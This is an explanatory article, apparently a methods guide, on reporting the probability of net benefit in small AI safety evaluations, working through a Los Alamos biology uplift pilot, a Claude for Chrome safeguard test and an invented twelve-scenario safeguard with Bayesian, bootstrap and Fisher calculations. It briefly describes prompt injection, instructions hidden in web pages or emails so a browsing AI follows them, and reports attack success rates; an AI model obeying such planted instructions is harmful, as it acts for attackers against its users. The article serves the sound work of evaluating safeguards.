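# Reporting the Probability of Net Benefit in Small AI Safety Evaluations

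## Why the average of a small safety evaluation can mislead

An AI safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI system could do or help someone do, or how well a safeguard limits that harm. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these evaluations, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what protections. Many evaluations are small. A trial may have ten participants, or a safeguard may be tested on a dozen scenarios, and the write-up usually gives one average. With so few scores, a single score can determine whether the average is good or bad. Some analysts therefore also report the probability of net benefit, which is the probability that the true average effect is beneficial, given the data, a statistical model and the analyst's starting assumptions.

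### Three kinds of evaluation, and why they stay small

An uplift trial compares how people with and without AI access perform the same task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Each had to get *E. coli* bacteria to take up a ring of foreign DNA and produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five participants could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

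In a before-and-after test of a safeguard, the evaluator runs attacks with the safeguard off and then on, and compares the attack success rates (successful attacks divided by attempts). In August 2025 Anthropic published such a test of Claude for Chrome, a version of its Claude model that operates a web browser. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an email in the hope that the AI will follow them. The attack success rate was 23.6% without the safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to a company statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). The test had 123 attacks but only 29 scenarios, and attacks that share a scenario may well succeed or fail together. A case is the independent unit that gets a score, so the safer count of cases here is 29. A case is normally a participant in an uplift trial and an attacker in a red-team campaign.

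A red-team campaign is an organised attempt by people, sometimes with software, to make an AI system behave harmfully. Anthropic used over a dozen experts for the biology part of Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. An exercise in the card for the later Mythos 5.1 had nine participants in five teams. The two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three teams of general microbiologists, yet the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A different set of five teams could easily have reversed the comparison.

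Some evaluations are larger. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers about their uplift studies, which had samples ranging from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. But the small studies tend to be in areas where the stakes are high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, several of which had 8, 10, 15 or 30 participants or teams.

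Their own study had 527 teams, and the work involved shows why few others are that large. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and experts rated each attack plan four to six times. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a laboratory trial takes weeks to months of work. In one Mythos Preview trial, PhD-level biologists each had 16 hours to write a protocol, and the groups had 6, 10 and 12 people. Real attackers also do not volunteer for research, so evaluators look for stand-ins with the right skills, who are scarce and expensive. Sometimes there are also too few tasks. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems a year.

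When failures are rare, a test can include thousands of attempts and still contain only a handful of them. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for a newer model, on a different internal test from the one with 29 scenarios. At a rate of 0.08%, an evaluator needs 1,250 attempts to expect one successful attack.

### Net benefit and its sign

A safeguard that blocks attacks usually blocks some legitimate work too. Net benefit puts the good and the bad on one scale:

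net benefit = harm avoided − *w* × cost

The weight *w* converts a safeguard's drawbacks, such as hours of blocked legitimate work, into the units of the harm. Suppose that in one scenario a safeguard prevents 6 units of harm and blocks 4 hours of work. The net benefit is 6 − 2 = 4 if *w* = 0.5 but 6 − 8 = −2 if *w* = 2, and the sign changes at *w* = 1.5. An evaluator who picks *w* after seeing the scores can therefore choose whether the safeguard shows a net benefit.

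Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a real trade-off of this kind. The company launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it announced narrower filters. In its tests, these reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over the request, by about 85%. If the new filters stop as much misuse as the old ones while blocking fewer legitimate queries, net benefit has risen for any positive *w*. The company gave no figure for *w*. Its launch decision implies that it gave a blocked query very little weight relative to the harm it feared, and a biologist who lost access might weigh the two differently.

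The sign of the effect needs the same care, because it depends on whom the participants represent. In the Los Alamos pilot, AI access was associated with a first-attempt completion rate 40 percentage points higher. This is a benefit for a laboratory that wants to train new staff. But if the ten participants stand in for people who might make a biological weapon, the net benefit of AI access for safety is minus 40 percentage points, before counting legitimate uses. Other uplift trials don't have this ambiguity. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers reproduced the computations of 20 papers, a task where a positive effect of AI help is good.

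The word "uplift" adds to the confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when access may also leave performance unchanged or lower it. In safeguard tests, a negative change can be an improvement. In the Claude for Chrome test, the attack success rate changed by −12.4 points, which is a benefit of +12.4 points before costs. "A 90% probability of a positive effect" could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on the measure. Evaluators can prevent this ambiguity by stating before the analysis that values above zero mean better for safety, and reversing the sign of the data where necessary.

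### Twelve scenarios and one large score

Take an invented safeguard that an evaluator has scored on 12 scenarios. Each score is a net benefit, so a number above zero means that the safeguard did more good than harm in that scenario:

−2, −2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 40

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of cases, 36 / 12 = 3.0. The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two, and here it is −0.5. The score of 40 is a dominant case, one so large that removing it changes the size or the sign of the average. The mean of the other eleven scores is −4 / 11, or −0.36. The safeguard looks clearly worth having if judged by the mean of all twelve scores, even though it did harm in six scenarios and good in four.

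If the 40 is genuine, it would be a mistake to discard it or to report only the median. People install safeguards largely to guard against rare disasters, and the median would still be −0.5 if the 40 were a 4 or a 4,000. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that when losses have a long tail (a few very large ones among many small ones), the tail is what matters and a good average can conceal it. Paskov and colleagues likewise note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour. Anthropic applied this principle in one trial of Mythos Preview, in which ten biologists drafted plans for a catastrophic agent. The company would have treated a single plan as notable, regardless of the other nine, if graders had found it both credible and substantially improved by the model and the results had differed clearly from those of earlier models.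 The graders found no such plan.

The mean of 3.0 has a weakness of its own, though. It is the right answer only if scenarios like the one that scored 40 make up about a twelfth of what the safeguard will meet in use. Call their true share *f*, and let all other scenarios average −0.36, as the eleven did. The average net benefit is then

40*f* − 0.36(1 − *f*)

and this is above zero only when *f* exceeds about 0.9%, or one scenario in 111. Twelve scenarios are far too few to settle whether *f* is one in twelve or one in 111. Even at the lower rate, about one random set of twelve in ten would contain such a scenario. And if the evaluator chose the scenarios by hand, as often happens, the share of extreme ones in the test may reflect the evaluator's choices more than the world.

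So the first step is to define the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis tries to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends specifying its population, treatment, comparator and outcome before collecting data. For the invented safeguard, the estimand might be the average net benefit, compared with no safeguard, over the attacks that users will meet in the next six months. The 3.0 is a point estimate, or single best guess, of that quantity.

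Small trials are very sensitive to how success is defined. The 40-point gap at Los Alamos comes from counting people who finished on the first attempt. Both groups had a second try, and over two attempts four of five people finished with AI and three of five without it. If success also requires that the laboratory's instruments confirmed the protein, the counts are three of five and two of five. Either change reduces the gap to 20 points, which is one person in groups of five.

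### The usual statistics, in plain words

The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the evaluation with fresh cases from the same population. The usual estimate is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) divided by the square root of the number of cases. For the twelve scenarios, that is 11.7 / √12, or about 3.4, which is larger than the mean. Without the score of 40 it would be 0.39, so that one score accounts for nearly all the apparent uncertainty as well as all the apparent benefit.

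A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated evaluations. For the twelve scenarios, the textbook formula gives an interval from −4.4 to 10.4. With so few cases, the formula relies on the scores roughly following a bell curve. These scores do not, because eleven are small and one is 40, so the actual capture rate may be far from 95%.

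A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the true average were exactly zero and the model's other assumptions held. For the twelve scenarios it is about 0.39. This does not mean there is a 39% probability that the safeguard is useless, and a high p-value from a small test is weak evidence of anything because small tests often miss real effects. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a trial with 30 people per group would detect a moderate true effect of 0.4 standard deviations only about one time in three. *Principles and Guidelines* puts the chance below 20%, which fits the stricter threshold of 0.005 that it recommends for novel claims. It adds that any effects that pass the threshold in such small trials will be substantial overestimates, so a large average from a small study deserves some suspicion even when it is statistically significant.

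None of these numbers is the probability that the safeguard works. To calculate that probability, an analyst needs a prior, a probability distribution describing how plausible each possible effect was before the data came in. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. In the simplest case, the safeguard either helps or does not, and the analyst starts at even odds. If the observed result is twice as likely when the safeguard helps, the odds become two to one, and the posterior probability that it helps is 67%. If the analyst had started at odds of one to four, the same data would give odds of one to two, or 33%. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true effect with 95% posterior probability. Many people mistakenly read confidence intervals this way, but that reading requires a prior. The name of an interval does not always show which kind it is. *How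 to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses "confidence interval" even for intervals that are technically credible intervals.

One can reasonably argue against calculating any of this on so few cases. Arawjo's software for analysing AI evaluations, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 cases, so it would report none for the twelve scenarios. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, where a detailed description of what people did with the AI is more useful. This caution seems right, but somebody still has to decide whether to switch the safeguard on, with a mean of 3.0, a median of −0.5 and one scenario responsible for the difference. That person will want to know how likely the safeguard is to help at all, and whether that is the right question.

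## Decide which probability to report

For the twelve scenarios, an analyst could report "the chance that the safeguard helps" as 33%, 60%, 69% or 80% without making an arithmetic error, depending on which question the analyst was answering. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which question that was.

### The average effect and the share of cases

The probability of net benefit is about the true average. If Δ is the average net benefit over the target population, then

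probability of net benefit = Pr(Δ > 0 | data, model, prior)

The simplest calculation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and uses a flat prior, which treats every possible average as equally plausible beforehand. The posterior for the twelve scenarios then centres on the mean of 3.0, with a spread based on the standard error of 3.4, and about 80% of it lies above zero. Given these scores, this model and this prior, there is about an 80% probability that the safeguard does more good than harm on average, which is useful to someone who must switch it on for everyone or for no one.

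The share of cases that benefit is a simpler quantity:

share of cases that benefit = cases with a score above zero / all cases

Here the safeguard did more good than harm in 4 of the 12 scenarios tested, a share of 33%. So it probably helps on average, even though it usually doesn't help. This is possible because the average takes the size of each score into account, while the share counts the score of 40 the same as a score of 1.

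The share ignores the size of the effect, and the probability of net benefit largely ignores it too. If the score of 40 had been 4,000, the mean would have risen from 3 to 333, but the share would have stayed at 33% and the probability of net benefit would have risen only from 80% to 83%. One enormous score increases the standard error almost as much as the mean, so under the bell-curve model no single score, however large, could push the probability past 83%. Both numbers should therefore be reported with the point estimate.

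### When the two groups are different people

In a before-and-after test, every scenario has its own difference, but in an uplift trial each participant usually works either with AI or without it. Person *i* would get result *Y*ᵢ(1) with AI and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it. The share of people who benefit is Pr(*Y*ᵢ(1) > *Y*ᵢ(0)), but such a trial provides only one of the two results for each person.

For success-or-failure outcomes, the data only put limits on this share. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the success rates with and without AI, *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* gives them as

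max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)

If the first-attempt rates in the Los Alamos pilot (three in five with AI, one in five without it) were the true rates, between 40% and 60% of people would finish with AI and fail without it. Having only five people per group adds further uncertainty to that range.

A two-group trial can estimate something else, the chance that a random treated case beats a random control:

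random-pair chance = Pr(*Y*ᵢ(1) > *Y*ⱼ(0)) + ½ Pr(*Y*ᵢ(1) = *Y*ⱼ(0))

The letters *i* and *j* stand for two different people. The pilot has 25 possible pairs of one participant with AI and one without. The participant with AI did better in 12 pairs and worse in 2, and the other 11 were ties, so the random-pair chance is (12 + 5.5)/25, or 70%. This is the chance that a random participant with AI did better than a random participant without it, counting ties as half, and not the percentage of people AI helped.

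*On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) criticises an article that made this mistake about a weight-loss drug. People on the drug ended up one pound lighter on average than people on a placebo, and a random person on the drug had a 48.6% chance of being heavier than a random person on the placebo. The article took this to mean that 48.6% of patients got worse. But if the drug took exactly one pound off everybody, nobody got worse. The 48.6% mostly reflects how much people's weights already differ.

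The share of people who benefit and the random-pair chance can even fall on opposite sides of 50%. Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, repeats an example from the statistician David Hand, in which three people would score 5, 1 and 3 without treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. Two of the three gain, but a treated person beats an untreated one in only three of the nine possible pairings. Greenland and colleagues note that, for bell-shaped outcomes, such a reversal is possible whenever the random-pair chance is between 17% and 83%. Taken as a rough guide, that range includes the pilot's 70%. The two quantities are equal if ties are impossible and a person's result with AI is unrelated to their result without it. Such independence is implausible in a laboratory task, because a careful person will tend to do well either way.

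The random-pair chance is also a poor way to choose among several safeguards. There are sets of four dice in which each die beats the next two times out of three and the last beats the first, and safeguards could form the same kind of circle. Eckles quotes the statistician Thomas Lumley's explanation that a decision has to weigh how much better and how much worse people become, which a count of wins leaves out. The random-pair chance is more useful for describing how clearly the two groups' results are separated.

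### The next scenario and the next evaluation

The predictive probability is about results that nobody has seen yet. For the average of *m* new scores, it is

predictive probability = Pr(average of *m* new scores > 0 | data, model, prior)

Under the bell-curve model with a flat prior, the safeguard has a 60% probability of showing a benefit in one new scenario and a 73% probability of showing an average benefit across twelve new scenarios. As the number of new scenarios, *m*, grows, this probability approaches 80%, the probability that the true average is a benefit. It is lower for small *m* because the average of the new scores varies around the true average, which is itself uncertain.

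Eckles reports that Sam Zhang and colleagues found that data scientists, university faculty and medical professionals all tended to mistake certainty about an average for certainty about individual outcomes. For this reason, *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) recommends stressing the words "on average".

The 60% is doubtful because only four of the twelve scenarios showed a benefit and the scores don't follow a bell curve. If the analyst only counts whether each score is above zero, and starts by treating every possible share of positive scores as equally plausible, the predictive probability for one new scenario is 5/14, or 36%. That seems the better answer for a user who wants to know what will happen next time. The gap between 60% and 36% is also a reason to be wary of the 80%, which comes from the same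 bell curve. Any predictive probability also assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, which may be false if attackers adapt to a safeguard.

### One minus a p-value

Standard software reports a p-value, and some analysts turn it into a probability of benefit by subtracting it from one. The version they need is one-sided, so it counts only results in the favourable direction:

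1 − *p*, where *p* = Pr(a result at least as favourable as the observed one | Δ = 0)

For the twelve scenarios, the one-sided *p* is half of the two-sided 0.39, or about 0.20, so 1 − *p* is about 80%. Strictly, this means that if the safeguard had no effect on average, about 80% of repeated evaluations would give a less favourable result. Hounton and Newlands (2012) interpreted 1 − *p* more generously in *Applying the Net-Benefit Framework for Analyzing and Presenting Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, reporting it as the probability that a new maternity-care programme in Burkina Faso was preferable.

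They had some justification, because 80% is also the probability of net benefit calculated above. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, show why the two match. Suppose the observed mean *x* has a known standard error *s*, and let Φ(*z*) be the proportion of a standard bell curve below *z*. The one-sided p-value is 1 − Φ(*x*/*s*). With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on *x* with spread *s*, and the proportion of it below zero is also 1 − Φ(*x*/*s*). If the analyst estimates *s* from the data, a similar match holds with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails. For success-or-failure data the match is only approximate, and in their simulations the gap shrank as the groups grew from 20 to 500.

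The match depends on the flat prior. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, points out that, compared with priors that are symmetric around zero and have a single peak there, a flat prior gives the lowest probability that the observed sign is wrong. A sceptic with such a peaked prior would therefore put the probability of net benefit at 80% at most. If the sceptic's prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation half the size of the standard error, the probability drops to about 65%.

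The probability of benefit can drop much further if the prior puts a large probability on there being no worthwhile effect. *Bayesian interpretation of p values in clinical trials* (Ferguson, 2021) gives an example where that prior probability is 80%. A p-value of 0.05 then leaves only a 59% probability of an important effect in a trial with 341 patients per group, and 54% with 683 per group. According to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, the statistician Harold Jeffreys accepted the p-value as the probability of a wrong sign only when an effect of exactly zero was not in question. An evaluator cannot rule out a zero effect when testing a filter that attackers may bypass.

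In small or skewed samples, the p-value also depends on which test the analyst picks. For the Los Alamos pilot, one minus *p* is 92% with the large-sample test that Shi and Yin use and 74% with Fisher's exact test. The posterior probability with flat priors on both success rates is 88%. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes a dispute over whether the telephone company Verizon made repairs more slowly for its competitors' customers than for its own. One group had only 23 repairs, including a clear outlier, and four tests of the same data gave one-sided p-values from 0.0044 to 0.0300, on either side of the regulator's threshold of 0.01.

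### The share of resamples with a positive mean

A bootstrap resample is a new set of twelve scores drawn at random from the original twelve, with repeats allowed. The analyst draws thousands of them and calculates

bootstrap share = resamples with a mean above zero / all resamples

For the twelve scenarios, about 69% of the sets redrawn from these scores have a positive average. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) interpret the same quantity as a posterior probability in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*. They tested a model that predicts death after a heart attack on data from 500 patients. In 75.9% of 10,000 resamples, using the model to decide whom to treat had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, and they took this as the probability that the model is truly the best strategy.

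Their argument relies on a close relative, the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every case a random weight and does produce a posterior under a noninformative prior. The two methods usually give similar numbers, but they differ for the twelve scenarios, where the Bayesian bootstrap gives about 90%. Around 35% of ordinary resamples leave out the 40, and most of those have a negative mean. The Bayesian bootstrap never leaves it out completely, and the average stays positive as long as the 40 has a weight of more than roughly 0.9%, the break-even share from the previous section.

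So three reasonable methods, none of which uses outside information about the safeguard, give 69%, 80% and 90%. Without the score of 40, the ordinary bootstrap gives 14%, the bell-curve model 19% and the Bayesian bootstrap 15%. The methods nearly agree, even in this small sample, because the remaining eleven scores are fairly symmetric. In large samples they generally converge because no single case dominates, the average behaves more like a draw from a bell curve, and the data outweigh any prior that isn't extreme. Drawing more resamples does not help because, as Hesterberg stresses, the bootstrap cannot overcome the weakness of a small sample.

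For small evaluations it therefore seems best to calculate the posterior probability directly and state the model and prior, rather than report a substitute and call it the posterior probability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) offers some support from simulated evaluations of language models with 3 to 100 questions. Intervals from the usual large-sample formula were unreliable in the small tests, while Bayesian credible intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But a direct calculation can still be wrong if the model fits badly, as the bell curve does here.

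### An effect large enough to matter

All the quantities so far use zero as the dividing line, so a tiny benefit counts as much as a large one. The remaining quantity moves the line to δ, the smallest effect that matters, which the analyst sets in advance:

probability of an effect that matters = Pr(Δ > δ | data, model, prior)

If δ is 2 for the invented safeguard, the bell-curve model and flat prior give a 61% probability that the average net benefit is large enough to affect the decision, compared with an 80% probability that it is above zero.

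The gap was far wider when Efthimiou and colleagues reanalysed a trial that added the drug cetuximab to chemotherapy for colorectal cancer. Adding it had a 98% probability of reducing the death rate, but only an 8% probability of reducing it by at least 20%, the threshold they chose because the treatment is toxic. Median survival was 19.9 months with the drug and 18.6 without it. Across 234 statistically significant results from cancer trials, the probability of some benefit was always above 97%, but in 25 of them the probability of reaching the 20% threshold was below 50%.

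When a safeguard is costly to run, the probability that its effect exceeds δ is more informative than the probability of any benefit. It still doesn't show how far the effect might exceed δ or how much damage the safeguard would do if it were harmful.

| The reader's question | Quantity to report | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help on average? | Probability of net benefit | 80% (bell curve, flat prior) |
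| How many of the tested cases did it help? | Share of cases that benefit | 33% |
| Would a random person with AI outperform a random person without it? | Random-pair chance | 70% (Los Alamos) |
| Will it help in the next scenario? | Predictive probability | 36% (from the count of benefits) |
| How often does the average stay positive when the same scores are redrawn? | Bootstrap share | 69% |
| How unusual would this result be if there were no average effect? | One-sided p-value, reported as a p-value | 0.20 |
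| Is the average benefit large enough to act on? | Probability of an effect that matters | 61% (δ = 2) |

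## Calculate it for success-or-failure results

The calculation is simplest when the data are counts of successes in two groups. In the Los Alamos pilot, for example, three of five participants with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of five without it.

### From counts to a probability

Let θ₁ be the true success rate with AI, meaning the proportion who would succeed if a very large number of similar novices tried the task, and let θ₀ be the true rate without it. With a flat (or uniform) prior on each rate, the posterior after *s* successes and *f* failures is a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers:

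θ | data ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*)

The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. In the pilot, the posterior for the group with AI is Beta(4, 3), which has a mean of 57%, and the posterior for the group without AI is Beta(2, 5), which has a mean of 29%.

The analyst then draws a random rate from each posterior, notes which is higher, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which θ₁ exceeds θ₀ is the posterior probability that AI raises the success rate. In Python:

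```
from numpy.random import beta
ai = beta(1 + 3, 1 + 2, size=100000)
control = beta(1 + 1, 1 + 4, size=100000)
print((ai > control).mean())
```

The pilot's probability of net benefit is about 88%. An estimate from 1,000 random draws would typically be off by one percentage point, and one from 100,000 draws by a tenth of a point. Miller (2015), in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing*, gives an exact formula that needs no random draws, and it gives 29/33, or 87.9%, for the pilot. Miller warns users not to forget the 1 added to each count of successes and failures. Without these additions, the pilot's probability would be 93%. Phipps (2003), in *Inequalities Between Hypergeometric Tails*, traces the method to Carl Liebermeister, a German professor of medicine who published it in 1877.

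Across the same draws, the difference between the two rates averages 29 percentage points, less than the observed 40 because the prior pulls both rates towards 50%. The 95% credible interval runs from about −20 to +71 points. For misuse risk, a positive difference counts as harm, so the probability of net benefit for safety is 12%, before counting legitimate uses.

One participant's result can change the probability a lot. The probability would be 73% with one fewer success in the AI group, and 97% if the one successful participant without AI had failed.

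### Four definitions of success

Romero-Severson and colleagues published a pass-or-fail record for every participant, so a reader can repeat the calculation for other outcomes.

| Definition of success | With AI | Without AI | Probability that AI raises the rate | One-sided Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 88% | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 73% | 0.50 |
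| Protein confirmed, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 72% | 0.50 |
| Protein confirmed, first attempt only | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 73% | 0.50 |

The first definition gives the highest probability, and the other three nearly agree. The paper's methods section defines a successful outcome as detecting the protein, which supports using 72%, although there is a decent argument for using first attempts. Participants who got stuck received guidance from an expert before trying again, so a second attempt partly measures the expert's help. An analyst who saw all four results and reported only the 88% would overstate the evidence, even if the calculation was correct.

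Individual records also help catch errors. The paper's text mentions only one participant without AI who succeeded on the second attempt, but its table shows two, and the stated total of three successes requires two. If there were only one, the counts would be four of five with AI against two of five without, and the probability would be 88% instead of 73%.

### Why Fisher's exact test gives a different answer

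Fisher's exact test is the usual significance test for small tables of successes and failures. It takes the totals as given, and in the pilot four of the ten participants succeeded on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, those four successes could fall among the ten participants in 210 equally likely ways. In 55 of them, the AI group has at least three of the successes, so the one-sided p-value is 55/210, or 0.26.

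One minus this p-value is 74%, well below the 88% from the uniform priors. Patricia Altham explained the gap in 1969 by proving that Fisher's one-sided p-value is also a posterior probability that the effect goes the other way, but under a peculiar prior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes this prior as assuming perfect performance in one group and the worst possible performance in the other. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, adds that it favours the hypothesis that the data count against. For the pilot, the prior assumes that novices nearly always succeed without AI and nearly always fail with it.

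Fisher's answer is what the uniform-prior calculation would give if we removed one success from the group with AI and one failure from the group without it, leaving two successes out of four against one out of four. Removing two favourable results matters a great deal when there are only ten results in total, but it would hardly matter in a trial with 500 people per group.

Few evaluators would choose that prior deliberately. Phipps also reports general agreement that the test is conservative, with an actual false-alarm rate often less than half the rate the analyst set. One common correction, the mid-P, counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For the pilot it gives 0.14, and one minus that is 86%, close to the Bayesian answer. The statistician Andrew Gelman says he hates the test when introducing a reader's question in *What is the Bayesian counterpart to the so-called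 Fisher exact test?* (2009). *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984) defends it, arguing that its critics rely too much on fixed significance levels and wrongly reject the case for taking the totals as given.

Howard gives a better reason to distrust the 88%. Separate uniform priors imply that one group's success rate gives no information about the other's. Suppose an evaluator learned that 80% of novices succeed with the internet alone. Under these priors, the evaluator would have to conclude that adding AI has an 80% chance of making them worse, because 80% of the possible rates with AI are lower. That conclusion is implausible, because the same kind of people doing the same task in the same laboratory should succeed at similar rates.

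Howard therefore proposes a prior that links the two groups' success rates. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and centres one group's value on the other's with a standard deviation of 1. If one rate were known to be 50%, the other would have a 95% chance of lying between 12% and 88%. This is still a weak assumption, but it reduces the probability that AI helps from 88% to 79% for the pilot's first attempts. The change is similar in Howard's own example of one success in five against four in five, where the probability that the true order is the reverse of the observed one is 4.0% with separate uniform priors, 10.3% with Fisher's test and 11.4% with the linked prior.

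In *A Puzzle of Proportions*, Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) also recommend linked priors, but for testing whether two rates are exactly equal. They measure the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. In a trial of blood-pressure treatment in pregnancy, 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost the pregnancy. Separate priors on the two rates gave a Bayes factor of 12.30 in favour of no difference, while their preferred prior gave only 1.17. They attribute most of the difference between these Bayes factors to the log-odds scale rather than the link. They also note that, across the 39 published results they reanalysed, the posterior distributions from the two approaches lead to very similar conclusions. A ten-person pilot has much less data to outweigh the prior, so it seems sensible to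 report the probability under both separate and linked priors, here 88% and 79%.

### Whether a pilot this small should have a number at all

Romero-Severson and colleagues would probably object to calculating this probability at all. They argue against formal hypothesis tests on the grounds that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They also learned things from watching the volunteers that they could not have learned from a success rate. For example, an earlier multimodal version of ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

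They are right that a significance test would have been of little use here. With five people per group, a one-sided Fisher test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the success counts are 5 to 0, 5 to 1 or 4 to 0. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, as observed on the first attempt, the test would reach that threshold only 14% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 22 people per group.

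However, this argument against testing applies to tiny samples, not to uplift studies in general. Random assignment exists to deal with differences in aptitude, and larger groups make an accidental imbalance less likely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a larger laboratory trial that compared internet access with internet access plus mid-2025 AI models. Scientists who did not know which group a participant belonged to judged the results against criteria set in advance. The trial found no statistically significant improvement in its main outcome, success at all three core tasks, although there were signs of higher completion rates on individual tasks. So formal testing is feasible, and it can produce a result that researchers would not have predicted from a pilot.

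The pilot paper also suggests a rule of thumb for sample size: divide one by the probability that the imagined attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker who gives up after 1% of failures, the rule gives about 100 people with AI access. The pilot had five, which corresponds to a not very determined attacker who gives up after one failure in five.

Their objection to a single yes-or-no verdict is weaker against a posterior probability, which requires no verdict. Readers also draw conclusions when the number is left out. The paper calls its results "consistent with" uplift. A commentary, *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), calls the direction "suggestive". A newsletter item, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), goes further, saying the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".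 These three descriptions could leave a reader anywhere from mildly interested to nearly certain. "Between 72% and 88%, depending on the outcome, with separate uniform priors" is more informative, provided the descriptive observations appear beside it.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

A probability of 88% should come with an interval, and the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* show how much the choice of interval method matters. Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This made 80,000 simulated evaluations. They repeated the whole process five times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

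The normal-theory interval is the usual one, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The bootstrap interval covers the middle 95% of the resampled rates. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed one, so it keeps a sensible width even when every answer is right. At 100 questions, 95% normal-theory intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time. The paper shows its other results as graphs, but for the smallest samples an exact calculation on the same design gives these figures for 95% intervals:

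| Interval | 3 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-theory | 50% | 77% |
| Bootstrap | 50% | 78% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95% | 95% |

The first two methods fail mainly because of perfect and zero scores. If a model answers all three questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The bootstrap has the same problem because resampling three successes always gives three successes. With three questions and true success rates spread uniformly between 0% and 100%, half of all evaluations end in a perfect or zero score.

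The Bayesian score in this table is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, which guarantees a score of 95% on average. The authors therefore also simulated cases where the prior was wrong, with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed at a single value. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide in the small samples, but they generally contained the true rate at least as often as the normal-theory intervals. For example, with ten questions and a true rate of 95%, the Bayesian interval contains the true rate 91% of the time and the normal-theory interval only 40%.

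The comparison between two groups has similar problems. For the pilot, the normal-theory interval for the difference runs from −15 to +95 percentage points, and the upper end would require almost everyone to succeed with AI and almost nobody without it. Intervals based on Fisher's test are instead too conservative. They contain the true odds ratio (the odds of success in one group divided by the odds in the other) at least as often as the stated confidence level, but 43.5% of them were infinitely wide in the simulations with three questions per model.

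Bowyer and his co-authors use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They acknowledge that an informative prior could give narrower intervals, but only if the information behind it is correct, and that information is often missing or unreliable in practice. A uniform prior is still an assumption, and in groups of five its two imaginary results make up two-sevenths of the information about each rate. A sceptical prior would also reduce the pilot's 88%.

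### Clusters and pairs

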